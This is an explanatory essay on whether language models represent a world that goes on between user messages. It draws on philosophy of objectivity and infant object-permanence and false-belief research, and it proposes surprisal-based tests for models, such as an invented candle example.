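# Do language models represent a world that continues without them as observer?

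## What would it mean for a language model to represent a world that goes on without it?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Today's models, which run chatbots and coding assistants, are neural networks. Each contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers tune by having the network predict the next piece of text in many documents. In the world where people use these models, water boils and colleagues change their plans whether or not anyone is typing. A model receives only text, and only when someone or something sends it. Experiments can partly answer whether it still represents the world as continuing in the meantime, much as psychologists test whether an infant expects a hidden toy to be where it was. The answer also depends on what "represent" should mean for such a system.

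### What reaches the model, and when

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as a conditional probability distribution, p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), where xᵢ is the next token (a word or part of a word) and x₁ … xᵢ₋₁ are the tokens before it. Those earlier tokens are the context, which is all the text the model can read when it computes the next token, including instructions, earlier messages, and any documents or tool results. To produce a reply, software runs the network, picks a token from the resulting distribution, adds it to the context, and repeats these steps until the reply is complete, when the computation stops. The conversation does not change the network's weights, and when the user writes again, the same network processes the longer text. Some products save notes and insert them into later contexts, and developers release retrained versions, but the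 model still computes nothing between a reply and the user's next message.

The context therefore contains no trace of a pause unless something, such as a timestamp, records it. Two messages can produce exactly the same input whether they are sent a second or an hour apart. *Large Language Models Live in Time*, a post that its author labels "wild brainstorming", suggests that a model might more naturally measure time in tokens, runs of the network, or steps in a simulated environment, a list it borrows from Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming AIs. None of these units corresponds to a fixed amount of clock time, if only because users take as long as they like to answer.

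### Four claims about one pot

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a pot of lentils is on the stove, asks how high the heat should be, gets an answer and stops writing. The next message reads, "Sorry, I was on the phone for an hour. When do I add the salt?"

A good reply depends partly on persistence, the expectation that a thing still exists while nobody observes it. The pot is still on the stove even though no message has mentioned it since. A good reply also depends on expecting unseen change. After an hour on the heat, the water has probably gone, and the user should look at the pot before thinking about salt. A model could easily have the first expectation without the second. It would then represent the pot as still on the stove and the lentils as still simmering, and explain when to season them.

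The user might add that a flatmate came home halfway through the call. The flatmate may have switched off the burner, and would then know something about the pot that the user does not. To allow for this, a model has to represent other agents as having their own access to events. Besides representing how water behaves, it needs some record of where each person was and what they could see.

The remaining claim is that the model represents itself as part of the world it describes. Its earlier answer was an event in that kitchen, and if it recommended high heat, that answer is one of the causes of the burnt lentils. The user spent the hour doing things that don't appear in the context, and will receive the model's reply and may act on it. A model might describe kitchens and flatmates flawlessly and still not represent itself as part of the same world. This claim connects the question to situational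 awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in.

The same messages could also appear in a short story. The described world, meaning the situation a text sets out, whether true or invented, would then contain the same pot and phone call, and the first three claims would still apply to it. But if the story's author stops writing mid-scene, no time passes in the fictional kitchen and nothing burns. In the actual world, where the model runs and its outputs have effects, the pot can burn during a pause between messages. The pause should therefore matter a great deal in the actual world and not at all in the story, even when the wording is identical, so good results on stories cannot establish how a model treats a real user's absence.

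Knowing a general fact is also different from using it. A model can produce the sentence "Things go on existing when nobody perceives them" because its training text contains many like it, and it can state that water boils away for the same reason. The returning user asked about salt, so the model has to take evaporation into account without being prompted.

### What philosophers have asked of a perceiver

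David Hume drew a similar distinction in *Of scepticism with regard to the senses*, a part of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He asked why people attribute a continued existence to objects that are not present to their senses and, as a separate question, why they suppose objects to be distinct from the mind. He argued that the senses cannot produce the belief in continued existence, because they would have to keep operating after they had stopped. He explained the belief instead by two features of experience, constancy and coherence. Constancy corresponds to persistence. Hume's bed, his table and the mountains outside are unchanged whenever he looks again. Coherence corresponds to unseen change, and Hume's example is nearly the same as the pot. When he returns to his room after an hour, the fire is not as he left it, but he has watched other fires change in the same way over the same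 time.

In a more elaborate case, Hume is sitting with his face to the fire when he hears a door turn on its hinges, and a porter brings him a letter from a friend two hundred leagues away. All of this contradicts his past experience unless the door, the stairs, and the posts and ferries that carried the letter went on existing while he perceived none of them. Documents have similar gaps. They introduce a thing, stop mentioning it, and return to it in a changed state, so training favours a network that keeps track of the thing in between and thereby predicts the later mention better. Hume thought coherence alone was too weak to support the belief in continued existence. He argued that a habit cannot lead us to expect more regularity than we have observed, and that the imagination, like a galley that glides on after the rowers stop, has to supply the rest.

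In the second chapter of *Individuals* (1959), P. F. Strawson asked what a creature would need before it could think of objective things. He imagined a being that experiences only sound. Mandik sets out the argument in *Objectivity Without Space*. Objective things must be able to exist unperceived, so the listener must be able to meet one again and count it as the same one. Strawson held that this requires something like places where unheard sounds can be. As a substitute for space, he proposed a continuous background tone whose pitch serves as a location. If a tune fades as the pitch rises and grows louder again as the pitch falls back, the listener can suppose that the tune kept playing in between.

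Mandik rejects both steps. A flash of lightning can occur whether or not anyone sees it, even though nobody can see the same flash twice. And an unordered set of background noises (a washing machine, a saxophone, a crying baby) would distinguish one performance of a tune from another as well as the tone does. If Mandik is right, the lack of any spatial sense is no reason to rule out in advance that a system fed a single stream of text could represent objective things.

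Gareth Evans, Strawson's student, took up that chapter in "Things Without the Mind" (1980). *The Mind-Independence of Colour* (Allen, 2007) explains that, for Evans, conceiving of something as existing unperceived means fitting it into a "simple theory of perception", which separates the thing from the experience of it. The thinker also needs some conception of the thing beyond how it looks or sounds. Evans found this in a "primitive mechanics", a set of connected principles that give properties such as size, shape, motion and mass a meaning independent of sensation. This is a demanding standard for a language model, which would have to distinguish the pot from mentions of it.

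Tyler Burge thinks these demands are far too high. According to Begby's (2011) review of Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Burge objects that Strawson and Evans require a perceiver to represent the preconditions of objectivity, such as a difference between appearance and reality, before it can represent a physical object. Young children and most animals would then perceive no objects. Burge holds that a visual system gets from patterns of light to things in the environment by following principles it does not represent, just as the solar system follows Kepler's laws without representing them. He takes the mark of perception to be the capacity to represent a thing as the same while the stimulation it causes varies widely. Begby calls the criticism devastating as a point about perception, but he finds Burge uncharitable on details, such as refusing to let Strawson define "solipsistic"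 in his own way.

Burge was writing about perception, which he ties to causal contact with the environment, and a model that takes in only text has no perception. But in the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014), he allows that some of our connections to the environment run through other people, especially for concepts that language expresses. All of a text-only model's connections to kitchens would run through people. His objection then bears on how to test for the first two claims. A model could represent the pot as persisting and changing without having any theory of objectivity, and its ability to discuss such a theory is poor evidence either way. The claim about the model's own place in the world requires more, a working distinction between the model and what is not the model, which is close to what Strawson required.

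### Decodable, used, or shown in behaviour

In the same interview, Burge describes representational states as ones that function to be about something and can be accurate or inaccurate. Researchers have two main tools for finding states of roughly this kind inside a network. The first is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a given fact from the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the fact is decodable. The second is an intervention, in which researchers replace some of those activations and check whether the output changes as predicted. If it does, that shows the model uses the information.

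Andreas demonstrates both on a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe a set of propositions A, a third believe a different set B, and a third accept everything in both, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network on them without author labels. A linear probe on the network's state at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. Without intervention, the network produced articles consistent with an A author 31% of the time. When Andreas set its starting state to the average for A articles, it generated A-type propositions 89% of the time.

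He also reviews a 2021 study by Li, Nye and himself of real language models that read text adventures and simple laboratory protocols. Probes recovered the states of objects with up to 97% accuracy, including states that the text implied but did not mention. When the researchers edited the representation of a beaker from full to empty, the models never generated an instruction to pour it out. This is good evidence that the models used a representation of the beaker's state. It does not show that they represented unseen change, because the beaker's state followed from actions that the text reported. Other studies from the same period found that models made errors with negation and with which object a phrase referred to.

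Decodability is the weakest of these standards, because a network can carry information that never affects what it writes. Causal use is a stronger standard, but outsiders can test it only on models whose activations they can read and edit. With closed commercial models, they can observe only behaviour, which includes answers, choices, and sometimes the probabilities needed to calculate measures such as surprisal. A single correct answer may come from a remembered phrase. Correct answers across enough reworded and unfamiliar cases can make that explanation unlikely, but they support only the more modest claim that the model acts as though the pot has kept heating.

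### Many fragments or a modelled situation

*LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World*, an online essay whose examples come from GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, argues that a language model contains implicit models of many subjects but has no consistent way of choosing between them. The essay compares the language model to an improvising actor who changes roles as the wording changes. It adds that the model probably has no clear boundary between fantasy and reality, since it will calculate the kinetic energy of a bludger, a ball from the Harry Potter books. According to the essay, further training on human ratings makes some roles more likely but does not remove the others. A commenter replied that GPT-3.5 had labelled the bludger as belonging to the Harry Potter universe, and that flaws in the training on human ratings explain invented facts better than a missing world model does.

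Andreas starts from the fact that the people who write text have beliefs and aims. A single document is mostly coherent, even though the internet as a whole is not. To continue the sentence "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a model has to predict what else someone with that odd belief would say. He argues that models sometimes form partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author and of the people it mentions, and that these representations shape what comes next. In one of his examples, Syd eats the lunch that Lou left in the office freezer, and a version of GPT-3 continues the story by having Syd refill the box from a vending machine so that Lou would not notice. In another, the same model contradicted itself, writing that someone never ate grilled cheese before their mother died and that their mother always made it for them.

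The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. In the comments, the essay's author does not deny that the implicit models exist, but describes them as "a bunch of fragments". Andreas says that when a model is trained on authors who contradict each other, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold beliefs; he attributes beliefs to the agents it models in a given context. He cites a test that used questions chosen because the most common answer online is wrong. Models answered truthfully about 38% of the time after a generic prompt, 58% when the prompt presented the answers as the careful work of a "Professor Smith", and under 20% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. The prompts gave no information about the questions. In the same way, a model that fails with the pot might have the relevant knowledge but not use it because of the kind of speaker the context suggests.

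Both texts base their arguments on models that are now several generations old, but their disagreement still leads to different predictions. If a model has only loosely connected fragments of knowledge, it may correctly work out what happens to an unattended pot in a physics exercise but fail to do so in a chat about recipes. If prediction has led it to model the situation, it should give the same answer in both, unless the kitchen is fictional and the hour passed for the person typing but not in the story.

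## How do psychologists test what infants expect of things they cannot see?

Infants cannot say whether they think a hidden toy still exists, so psychologists infer it from behaviour, mainly where infants reach and how long they look. The two measures have often supported different conclusions.

### Searching for a covered toy

Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist whose observations of infants began this line of research, watched whether infants reached for hidden objects. When he covered an attractive toy with a cloth, infants younger than about nine months did not try to lift the cloth, although they could grasp both cloths and toys. *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) summarises his theory. Piaget concluded that for a young infant, an object stops existing when it disappears and starts existing again when it returns. He also thought that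 the infant does not separate the object from its own activity. If a toy vanishes, the infant repeats whatever it was doing, as though the action would bring the toy back. On this account, the infant does not expect objects to persist because it has no conception of a world apart from itself.

From about nine months, infants do lift the cloth, but they make a mistake known as the A-not-B error. An infant who has found a toy several times at place A watches an adult hide it at place B, and then reaches for A. Piaget thought the infant still tied the object to an action that had worked. Later researchers attributed the error to poor memory for places, interference from the earlier hidings, or difficulty suppressing a repeated movement. If the last explanation is right, an infant could know that the toy is at B and still reach for A.

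The younger infants' failure to search is just as ambiguous. An infant has to pull away the cloth in order to grasp the toy, and Piaget's own work on action showed that infants begin to chain actions in this way at about nine months. Baillargeon, Li and colleagues (2009) write in *An Account of Infants' Physical Reasoning* that researchers looked for other methods because such negative results are hard to interpret. In an early attempt, T. G. R. Bower and a colleague found that five-month-olds would reach for an object after the experimenters had darkened the room. Piaget's theory could explain that result too, because the infants might only have been finishing a reach they had begun with the lights on.

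### A screen that swings through a box

Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman wanted a test that required no reaching and whose results nobody could explain as infants continuing an earlier action. They used violation of expectation, a method in which researchers infer what a subject expected from its stronger reaction to an impossible or unlikely outcome.

The researchers began with habituation, showing the infant one event repeatedly until it lost interest. The infant sat on a parent's lap and watched a wooden screen, hinged to the floor of a display, swing back and forth through 180 degrees like a drawbridge. Each trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds. The series ended when looking time over three successive trials had fallen to half its initial level or less, which took about seven trials on average.

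An experimenter then placed a yellow box behind the screen, where the infant could see it until the screen rose and hid it. In the possible event, the screen swung 120 degrees, met the box and came back. In the impossible event, the screen swung the full 180 degrees, as if the box were gone, then came back to reveal the box where it had been. The experimenters produced the illusion with a one-way mirror and a second, identical display without a box. Two observers who could not see the events recorded where the infant was looking.

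The infants had just grown tired of watching the full swing, so an infant who took no account of the hidden box should have looked longer at the shorter swing, which was new. Instead, the 21 infants, whose average age was five months and 12 days, looked longer at the full swing, the impossible event, across three pairs of trials (F(1,83) = 13.66, p = 0.0004). Another 22 infants saw the same two movements with the box to one side, out of the screen's path, and showed no overall preference (p = 0.42).

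Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that five-month-olds expect a hidden box to go on existing in the same place and solid things not to pass through one another. The second expectation is a small part of Evans's "primitive mechanics". The screen reached the box's position only about three seconds after hiding it, and nothing was supposed to happen to the box in the meantime.

### Novelty and familiarity

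Infants can look longer at an event even if it does not strike them as impossible, because they look longer at new colours, shapes and movements and sometimes prefer a familiar sight that they have not finished taking in. In *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?* (2000), Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling tested whether such preferences could account for the screen result. They habituated 36 infants to one of three events, in which the screen made a full swing with no block, stopped at a block, or made a full swing apparently through a block. All the infants then watched all three events and a fourth, in which the screen made a short swing with no block. Varying which event was familiar let the researchers separate the effect of familiarity from that of impossibility. They concluded that novelty and familiarity determined how long the infants looked.

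The 1985 control group is some evidence against this explanation. The full swing was equally familiar to those infants, and they did not consistently prefer it. But the infants who saw it first looked longer at it on the first pair of trials, so the movement itself attracted them somewhat.

A dispute about one apparatus cannot settle whether the method works in general. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues addressed that in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (2024), a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 1,899 infants aged three to 12 months. A typical unexpected event was a ball that rolled off a platform and hovered. For each study they calculated two differences:

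- violation of expectation = looking at the unexpected event − looking at the expected event
- perceptual novelty = looking at the expected event − looking at the last habituation or familiarisation event

The expected event also looks new, so the second difference measures how much infants respond to a change in appearance alone. The effects were similar in size, at 2.1 seconds for violation of expectation and 1.7 seconds for perceptual novelty (0.29 and 0.24 in standardised units). But habituating infants, rather than showing them a fixed number of trials, increased the novelty effect and did not change the violation effect. The violation effect was also smaller in studies of older infants, while the novelty effect did not change with age. If infants were responding only to appearance, the same factors should have influenced both effects.

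One statistical test suggested that journals had favoured studies with large violation effects, so the true effect may be somewhat smaller than the analysis estimated, though another test found no sign of this bias. The analysis does not help settle the argument about the screen, because it does not include the 1985 study, but it does make looking times hard to dismiss altogether.

### Objects that move while hidden

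In 1992 Elizabeth Spelke and three colleagues published experiments on objects that, unlike the box, move while hidden, which comes closer to unseen change. *Object individuation in young infants* (Wilcox and Baillargeon, 1998) uses one of them to illustrate the method. Four-month-olds saw a ball held above a gap in a raised surface. A screen then hid the surface and the floor below, the experimenter dropped the ball, and the screen was removed to show the ball on the floor. Once the infants had habituated to this sequence, they saw it with a ball that fitted the gap and with one too wide for it. They looked longer when the wide ball appeared on the floor. They had not seen either ball fall, so their reaction depended on what could have happened behind the screen.

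Other experiments in the series showed a limit to this ability. The infants reacted when a hidden object seemed to have passed through an obstacle, but not when it had stopped unsupported in mid-air. Spelke's group concluded that solidity and continuity guide infants' reasoning before gravity and inertia do. An infant can thus expect a hidden ball to exist, and not to pass through walls or floors, without expecting it to keep falling.

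Search experiments give almost the opposite result. According to Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995), infants search best for an object that moves smoothly and reappears at a predictable place. They often fail when it changes speed or goes somewhere new, even if they could have found it by following its continuous path. Whether young infants seem to understand continuity or smooth motion better therefore depends on which response the experimenter records.

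### What another person sees, and what they missed

Reasoning about the flatmate in the kitchen requires perspective-taking, or working out what another person can see or knows. The psychologist John Flavell divided it into two levels, and *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) reviews the evidence on both. Children reach Level 1 at about two, when they can tell what another person does and does not see. They reach Level 2 at about four, when they understand that the same thing can look different to someone else. If a picture of a turtle lies flat on a table between a child and an adult, a child at Level 1 knows that the adult can see the turtle, but a child needs Level 2 to know that it is upside down for the adult.

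Someone who misses an event may also keep a belief that the event has made false. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the standard test of whether children understand this in 1983. A boy called Maxi puts chocolate in one cupboard and goes out, and his mother moves it to another. The experimenter asks the child where Maxi will look when he returns. If Maxi knew about the move, the child could answer correctly by saying where the chocolate is. Because he doesn't know, the child has to consider what Maxi believes. None of the three-year-olds in the experiment answered correctly, but some children between four and six did.

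In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used a version with two dolls, now called the Sally-Anne task, in which Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away. The basic result is one of the more reliable in developmental psychology. A 2001 meta-analysis that Zimmer cites found that fewer than 20% of children aged two and a half answered false-belief questions correctly, compared with about half of children roughly a year older.

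Psychologists disagree about why younger children fail. Some think these children lack the concept of a belief that can be wrong, while others think they have it but cannot manage the language and the competing answer at the same time. Wendy Clements and Perner found in 1994 that children between three and four and a half tended to look towards the place where a mistaken character would search, although more than half pointed to the wrong place when asked. This left open whether much younger children would succeed on a test without questions.

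### Fifteen-month-olds and a mistaken actor

Onishi and Baillargeon tested infants' expectations in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?* (2005). An actor played with a toy slice of watermelon, hid it in a green box opposite a yellow one, and reached into the green box on two further trials. Each infant then saw one of four changes. Afterward, the actor reached into one of the boxes and paused while an observer timed how long the infant looked.

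| What happened before the final reach | Toy's actual place | Actor's belief | Reach that infants watched longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor watched the yellow box move and return; the toy stayed put | Green | Green (true) | Yellow |
| Actor watched the toy move to the yellow box | Yellow | Yellow (true) | Green |
| Toy moved to the yellow box out of the actor's sight | Yellow | Green (false) | Yellow |
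| Actor watched the toy move to the yellow box, then missed its return | Green | Yellow (false) | Green |

There were 56 infants, seven for each combination of change and final reach. Their looking times followed the actor's belief in all four conditions, and the pattern was about as strong for false beliefs (F(1,24) = 16.69) as for true ones (F(1,24) = 14.49). Several simple rules would not produce this pattern. An infant who expected the actor to search where the toy really was would have shown the opposite pattern in both false-belief conditions. An infant who expected the actor to repeat her earlier reach into the green box would have been wrong whenever the actor believed the toy was in the yellow one.

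The results do fit a subtler rule, that people look for a thing where they last saw it. Onishi and Baillargeon considered this rule but preferred to credit infants with an understanding of belief, partly for theoretical reasons and partly because, in other experiments they had presented at conferences, infants predicted where an actor would search even when she had to infer the toy's location. Critics continued to favour behavioural rules, and Cecilia Heyes suggested in 2014 that the infants might be reacting to new combinations of colour, shape and movement. Whether infants follow a rule or understand belief matters less for the kitchen example than for psychology, because an observer who follows the rule still has to keep a record of what each person saw, separate from what actually happened. That record is enough to predict that an uninformed flatmate will expect the burner to be on.

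### A bystander whose belief is irrelevant

The infants in that experiment had a reason to attend to the actor, because she was searching. In *The social sense* (2010), Kovács, Téglás and Endress asked whether people keep track of others' beliefs even when those beliefs are irrelevant to what they are doing. Adults and seven-month-olds watched films in which a ball moved behind a screen and sometimes left again, while a cartoon character saw only part of what happened. When the screen dropped at the end, adults had to respond as soon as they detected the ball, and the researchers timed how long the infants looked.

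The adults' speed depended on the character's beliefs about the ball as well as their own. The character's beliefs still had an effect when the character had left by the end of the film (Medical Xpress, 2010). Kovács and colleagues concluded that people automatically register what others believe and retain that information after the others have left. That would be a strong form of the ability this report examines, since people would be representing an absent person's view of the world even when no task requires it.

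Phillips and colleagues (2015) ran 13 experiments with adults and obtained the same reaction times, but traced them to an attention check during the films. The timing of the check differed between conditions, and these differences produced the result that had seemed to show automatic tracking of belief. The infants did not have to respond to a check, so this explanation does not apply to them, but their result is harder to interpret without the parallel in adults. Other researchers have since reported an effect in adults that the attention check does not explain, and whether adults track beliefs automatically remains an open question.

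### Attempts to repeat the results

Several groups, including Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017), could not reproduce Onishi and Baillargeon's finding. In some partial replications of false-belief studies, children correctly anticipated the agent's action when the agent's belief was true but performed at chance when it was false. These children may distinguish someone who knows from someone who doesn't, without working out what the second person wrongly believes.

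Anticipatory looking, which records where a child looks before an agent acts, fared worse. In an influential 2007 study by Victoria Southgate and colleagues, 25-month-olds looked towards where an actor with a false belief should search. At least five groups failed to replicate it, including a two-laboratory team with some of the original researchers. Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy collected 65 published and unpublished studies using several methods, and found that failures and partial successes together outnumbered full successes. In many of the anticipatory-looking studies, children did not look ahead even in the opening trials, when nobody had a false belief, so those studies could not show much about whether children understand false beliefs.

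Supporters and critics of the early findings then collaborated on ManyBabies 2. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues reported its first results in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025). They tested 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults in 47 laboratories. In their animation, a bear chases a mouse through an opaque tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, with a box at each exit. Four familiarisation trials show that the bear goes where the mouse has gone. In the test, the mouse hides in one box, then moves to the other while the bear either watches or is away. The bear then enters the tunnel, the picture freezes for four seconds, and an eye tracker records which exit the viewer watches.

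Adults clearly distinguished between a bear that knew where the mouse was and one that did not. Of the time they spent looking at the exits, about 58% went to the exit nearer the mouse in the first case and about 38% in the second. Toddlers favoured the exit nearer the mouse in both cases, but more strongly when the bear was ignorant (roughly 66%) than when it knew (56%), the opposite of what Schuwerk and colleagues had predicted. The toddlers had anticipated the bear's exit during familiarisation, and the pattern was the same when only those who did so well were included, so the animation itself was not the problem.

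While the mouse changed boxes, adults glanced back and forth between it and the bear, especially when the bear was there to see the switch. Toddlers mostly followed the mouse. They may have had no attention left to register what the bear saw, regardless of what they understand about seeing. The consortium has not yet tested false beliefs, and its results are not direct evidence about the looking-time method that Onishi and Baillargeon used. Still, given these results, it would be rash to treat belief-tracking in the second year as an established benchmark. The evidence that infants expect hidden objects to persist is stronger.

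### Controls that came out of the disputes

The most useful control shows infants the same outcome in conditions that give it different meanings. Onishi and Baillargeon's actor reached the same way into the green box whether the reach fitted her belief or contradicted it, so a preference for green could not have produced their results. In the 1985 experiment, moving the box out of the screen's path served the same purpose. When experimenters cannot match the outcomes, it is safer to make the expected one look newer, so that a preference for novelty works against the hypothesis.

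Researchers use familiarisation checks to establish that a subject can follow the scene before anything difficult happens in it. Southgate's group analysed only children who had correctly anticipated the actor's reach on the second familiarisation trial. Later studies with the same rule had to discard many of their participants, so the ManyBabies team first piloted its animation until about two-thirds of toddlers' first looks went to the correct exit. The toddlers still had trouble with the test itself, which shows that passing such a check does not mean a subject will cope with the test.

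A false-belief test also needs a version in which the agent did see the change. Otherwise a child who always names the first hiding place will appear to understand belief. The two versions should differ in nothing else, which is hard to arrange. The ManyBabies bear leaves the scene in both conditions, so that its absence alone cannot explain a difference, but it stays away longer when it has to miss the switch. The researchers list this difference in timing as one possible reason for the toddlers' odd behaviour. Written stories can be matched more closely. The flatmate can be in the kitchen or in the hall when someone turns off the burner, while every other word stays the same.

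## How can a test of infant surprise be given to a language model?

Researchers can use a language model's next-token probabilities in place of an infant's looking time. They write two endings to a story, one that fits how the world works and one that does not, and compare the probabilities the model gives each. The model does not have to answer a question, just as the infants in the looking-time studies did not have to reach for anything.

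### From looking time to surprisal

The usual measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the text that followed:

S(w) = −log₂ P(w | context)

The unit is the bit. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving adds another bit. For an ending of several words, the researcher adds up the surprisals of the words. *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (2019) treats this number as the counterpart of the time a person spends reading a word, which psychologists take as a sign of how far the reader expected it. The counterpart of the infants' extra looking is then a difference:

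D = S(unexpected ending) − S(expected ending)

If D is 3 bits, the model gave the expected ending eight times the probability of the other. A model gives the same probabilities each time it reads the same text, so repeating a trial adds no information. Researchers therefore need many different stories, just as they need many infants when they run the test on infants.

An earlier method measured surprise in networks that process video. In *Probing Physics Knowledge Using Tools from Developmental Psychology*, Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2018) gave a network animations modelled on infant experiments. In one, a plank falls onto a block and ends up flat on the floor, as if the block had vanished. Before each frame, the network computed a probability distribution over compressed descriptions of what the frame might contain (the prior), and after receiving the frame it computed another (the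 posterior). The measure of surprise was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is the average of log(posterior / prior), weighted by the posterior. It is zero when a frame leaves the distribution unchanged and grows the more the distribution changes. The researchers chose it because earlier research had found that it predicts how long people look at something.

Surprisal is a special case of this divergence. Once the next word is known, the posterior gives it a probability of 1, so the divergence reduces to log(1 / P(w)).

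The training videos included planks falling flat on an empty floor, so the impossible ending was not visually new. Piloto and colleagues tested five concepts, including persistence and solidity, with 8,000 pairs of videos for each. When they trained a separate network for each concept, the divergence was higher on average for the impossible version in all five. When they trained one network on all five concepts together, the effect disappeared for containment, the expectation that an object moves with the container it is in. Researchers who test an existing language model cannot choose its training data, so they have to build their controls into the stories.

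### A candle in an empty house

This example and its numbers are invented. A story begins, "I struck a match, lit a tall candle, blew out the match and left the house for five hours. Then I looked at the candle again." It ends either "It was still tall" or "It was burnt down". Suppose a model gives "still tall" a probability of 1 in 4,096 and "burnt down" a probability of 1 in 256. Both are low because many other phrases could follow. The surprisals are 12 and 8 bits, so their difference, D, is 4 bits, which means the model gave "burnt down" 16 times the probability of "still tall".

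That result alone would mean little, because "burnt down" may be a common phrase in texts about candles. The researcher writes three more versions, changing "hours" to "minutes", "left the house" to "stayed in the room", or both. In a fifth version, the narrator blows out the candle instead of the match before leaving for five hours. The table shows the values of D, in bits, that four kinds of model might produce.

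| What drives the model's predictions | Five minutes, stayed | Five hours, stayed | Five minutes, away | Five hours, away | Five hours, away, candle out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candles burn whether or not anyone is there | −4 | +5 | −3 | +4 | −5 |
| Candles burn only while someone is there | −4 | +5 | −3 | −3 | −5 |
| "Candle" goes with "burnt down" | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| "Hours" goes with "burnt down" | −4 | +4 | −4 | +4 | +4 |

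The effect of time is D after five hours minus D after five minutes. In the first row, it is 9 bits when the narrator stays and 7 when the narrator leaves, which would indicate that the model represents unseen change. In the second row, it is 9 bits when the narrator stays and zero when the narrator leaves, because the model treats the candle as frozen while the house is empty. In the third row, it is zero in both cases.

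The subtraction removes the influence of word frequency. If "burnt down" is a rare phrase, its surprisal is higher by roughly the same amount in every version, so that amount cancels out. The effect of recency also cancels out across the first four versions. They all mention the tall candle at the same point, so a tendency to repeat recent words favours "still tall" equally in each.

Crossing time with presence can still mislead. A model that merely links long periods with things being used up would show a time effect of 8 bits in both cases, as in the last row, and would appear to represent unseen change. Only the version with the extinguished candle reveals that the model is relying on this link. A good set of stories would also include things that grow, such as rising dough, and things that stay the same, such as a brick.

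The effect of time need not be exactly the same size when the narrator stays as when the narrator leaves. A narrator who stays can replace a candle, and in stories a candle left burning in an empty house usually has some consequence.

Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of crossing on a large scale in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns either left or right, and the piano is then either to his right or to his left. Each ending fits only one beginning. A model earns full marks only if it gives each ending a higher probability after the beginning that fits, so a general preference for one ending doesn't raise its score. The best of 20 open models scored 0.80 on 4,374 such items, where guessing would earn 0.5 and people scored 0.95. Models did worst on spatial relations and best on social interactions.

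Even with this design, surface features affected the models' scores. Ivanova and colleagues also scored the items with a simple method that adds up numerical representations of the words and ignores their order. This method scored only 0.39 overall, but the language models tended to do better where it did better, while people's scores did not follow this pattern. The models' scores also changed somewhat when the researchers substituted other names and objects. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher, but the same influences could still affect a candle test.

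### What researchers have tried

*BABYREASONINGBENCH* (Dhole, 2026) turned 19 tasks from developmental psychology into multiple-choice questions, with 11 questions per task. GPT-5.2 drafted the questions, and Dhole checked them. Dhole tested two small networks, trained on 10 million and 100 million words of the kind that children hear and read, and counted the option with the lowest total surprisal as each network's answer.

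On the questions modelled on Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment with the mistaken actor, the first network answered nine of 11 correctly and the second ten. Each answered seven of the Sally-Anne questions correctly. But on questions about working out causes, the network trained on ten times as much text answered two correctly, compared with nine for the other. Averaged over all the tasks, the first network scored 52% and the second 54%. Each task consists of one question and ten variants of it, so a high score may reflect lucky wording. None of the tasks involves a hidden object that persists or a process that continues unobserved. Dhole considers most of the tasks trivial for leading models when they are posed in words.

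*Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2026), a study of contradictions in stories, comes closer to the candle design. It used 25 pairs of stories, 18 of them from research on human readers. In one pair, Mary orders a cheeseburger and fries. Earlier in the story, one version describes her as a strict vegetarian and the other as someone who never worries about her diet. The sentence about her order is identical in both, so its wording cannot explain a difference in results.

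The researchers calculated perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token, for six open models with 7 to 72 billion weights. All six gave the sentence a higher perplexity, on average, when it contradicted the story. Perplexity distinguished contradictory stories from coherent ones with 69% to 88% accuracy, depending on the model. The models reacted more strongly when an event clashed with its setting, such as rain in a desert, than when a character acted against type. Human reading times showed no such difference. A model can learn about deserts from its training text, but it has to learn what Mary eats from the story. The candle test requires both kinds of knowledge, because the model has to learn from the story that the candle is lit and use general knowledge of how candles burn.

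An event can be unlikely without contradicting anything, so de Langis and colleagues added a version in which a friend has wrongly assumed that Mary is the vegetarian people were talking about, which means the cheeseburger makes sense. Probes of the models' activations distinguished the contradictory stories from the original coherent ones with 80% to 92% accuracy, but from the explained stories with only 41% to 64%. The researchers suggest that the models may register that an event is unexpected without registering that it is incoherent. But the probes were just as poor at distinguishing the explained stories from the coherent ones (43% to 54%), so the results do not show that the models grouped the explained stories with the contradictory ones.

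Other studies test what models infer about things a story doesn't state. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) compares the probabilities that a model assigns to two hiding places in false-belief stories, controlling for which place the story mentions first and last. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) extends the method to 41 open models. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025), by several of the researchers behind the Mary study, uses events that a story leaves unfinished. For example, "John was walking home" does not imply that he is at home. Models were much less accurate than people when asked whether such an end state held.

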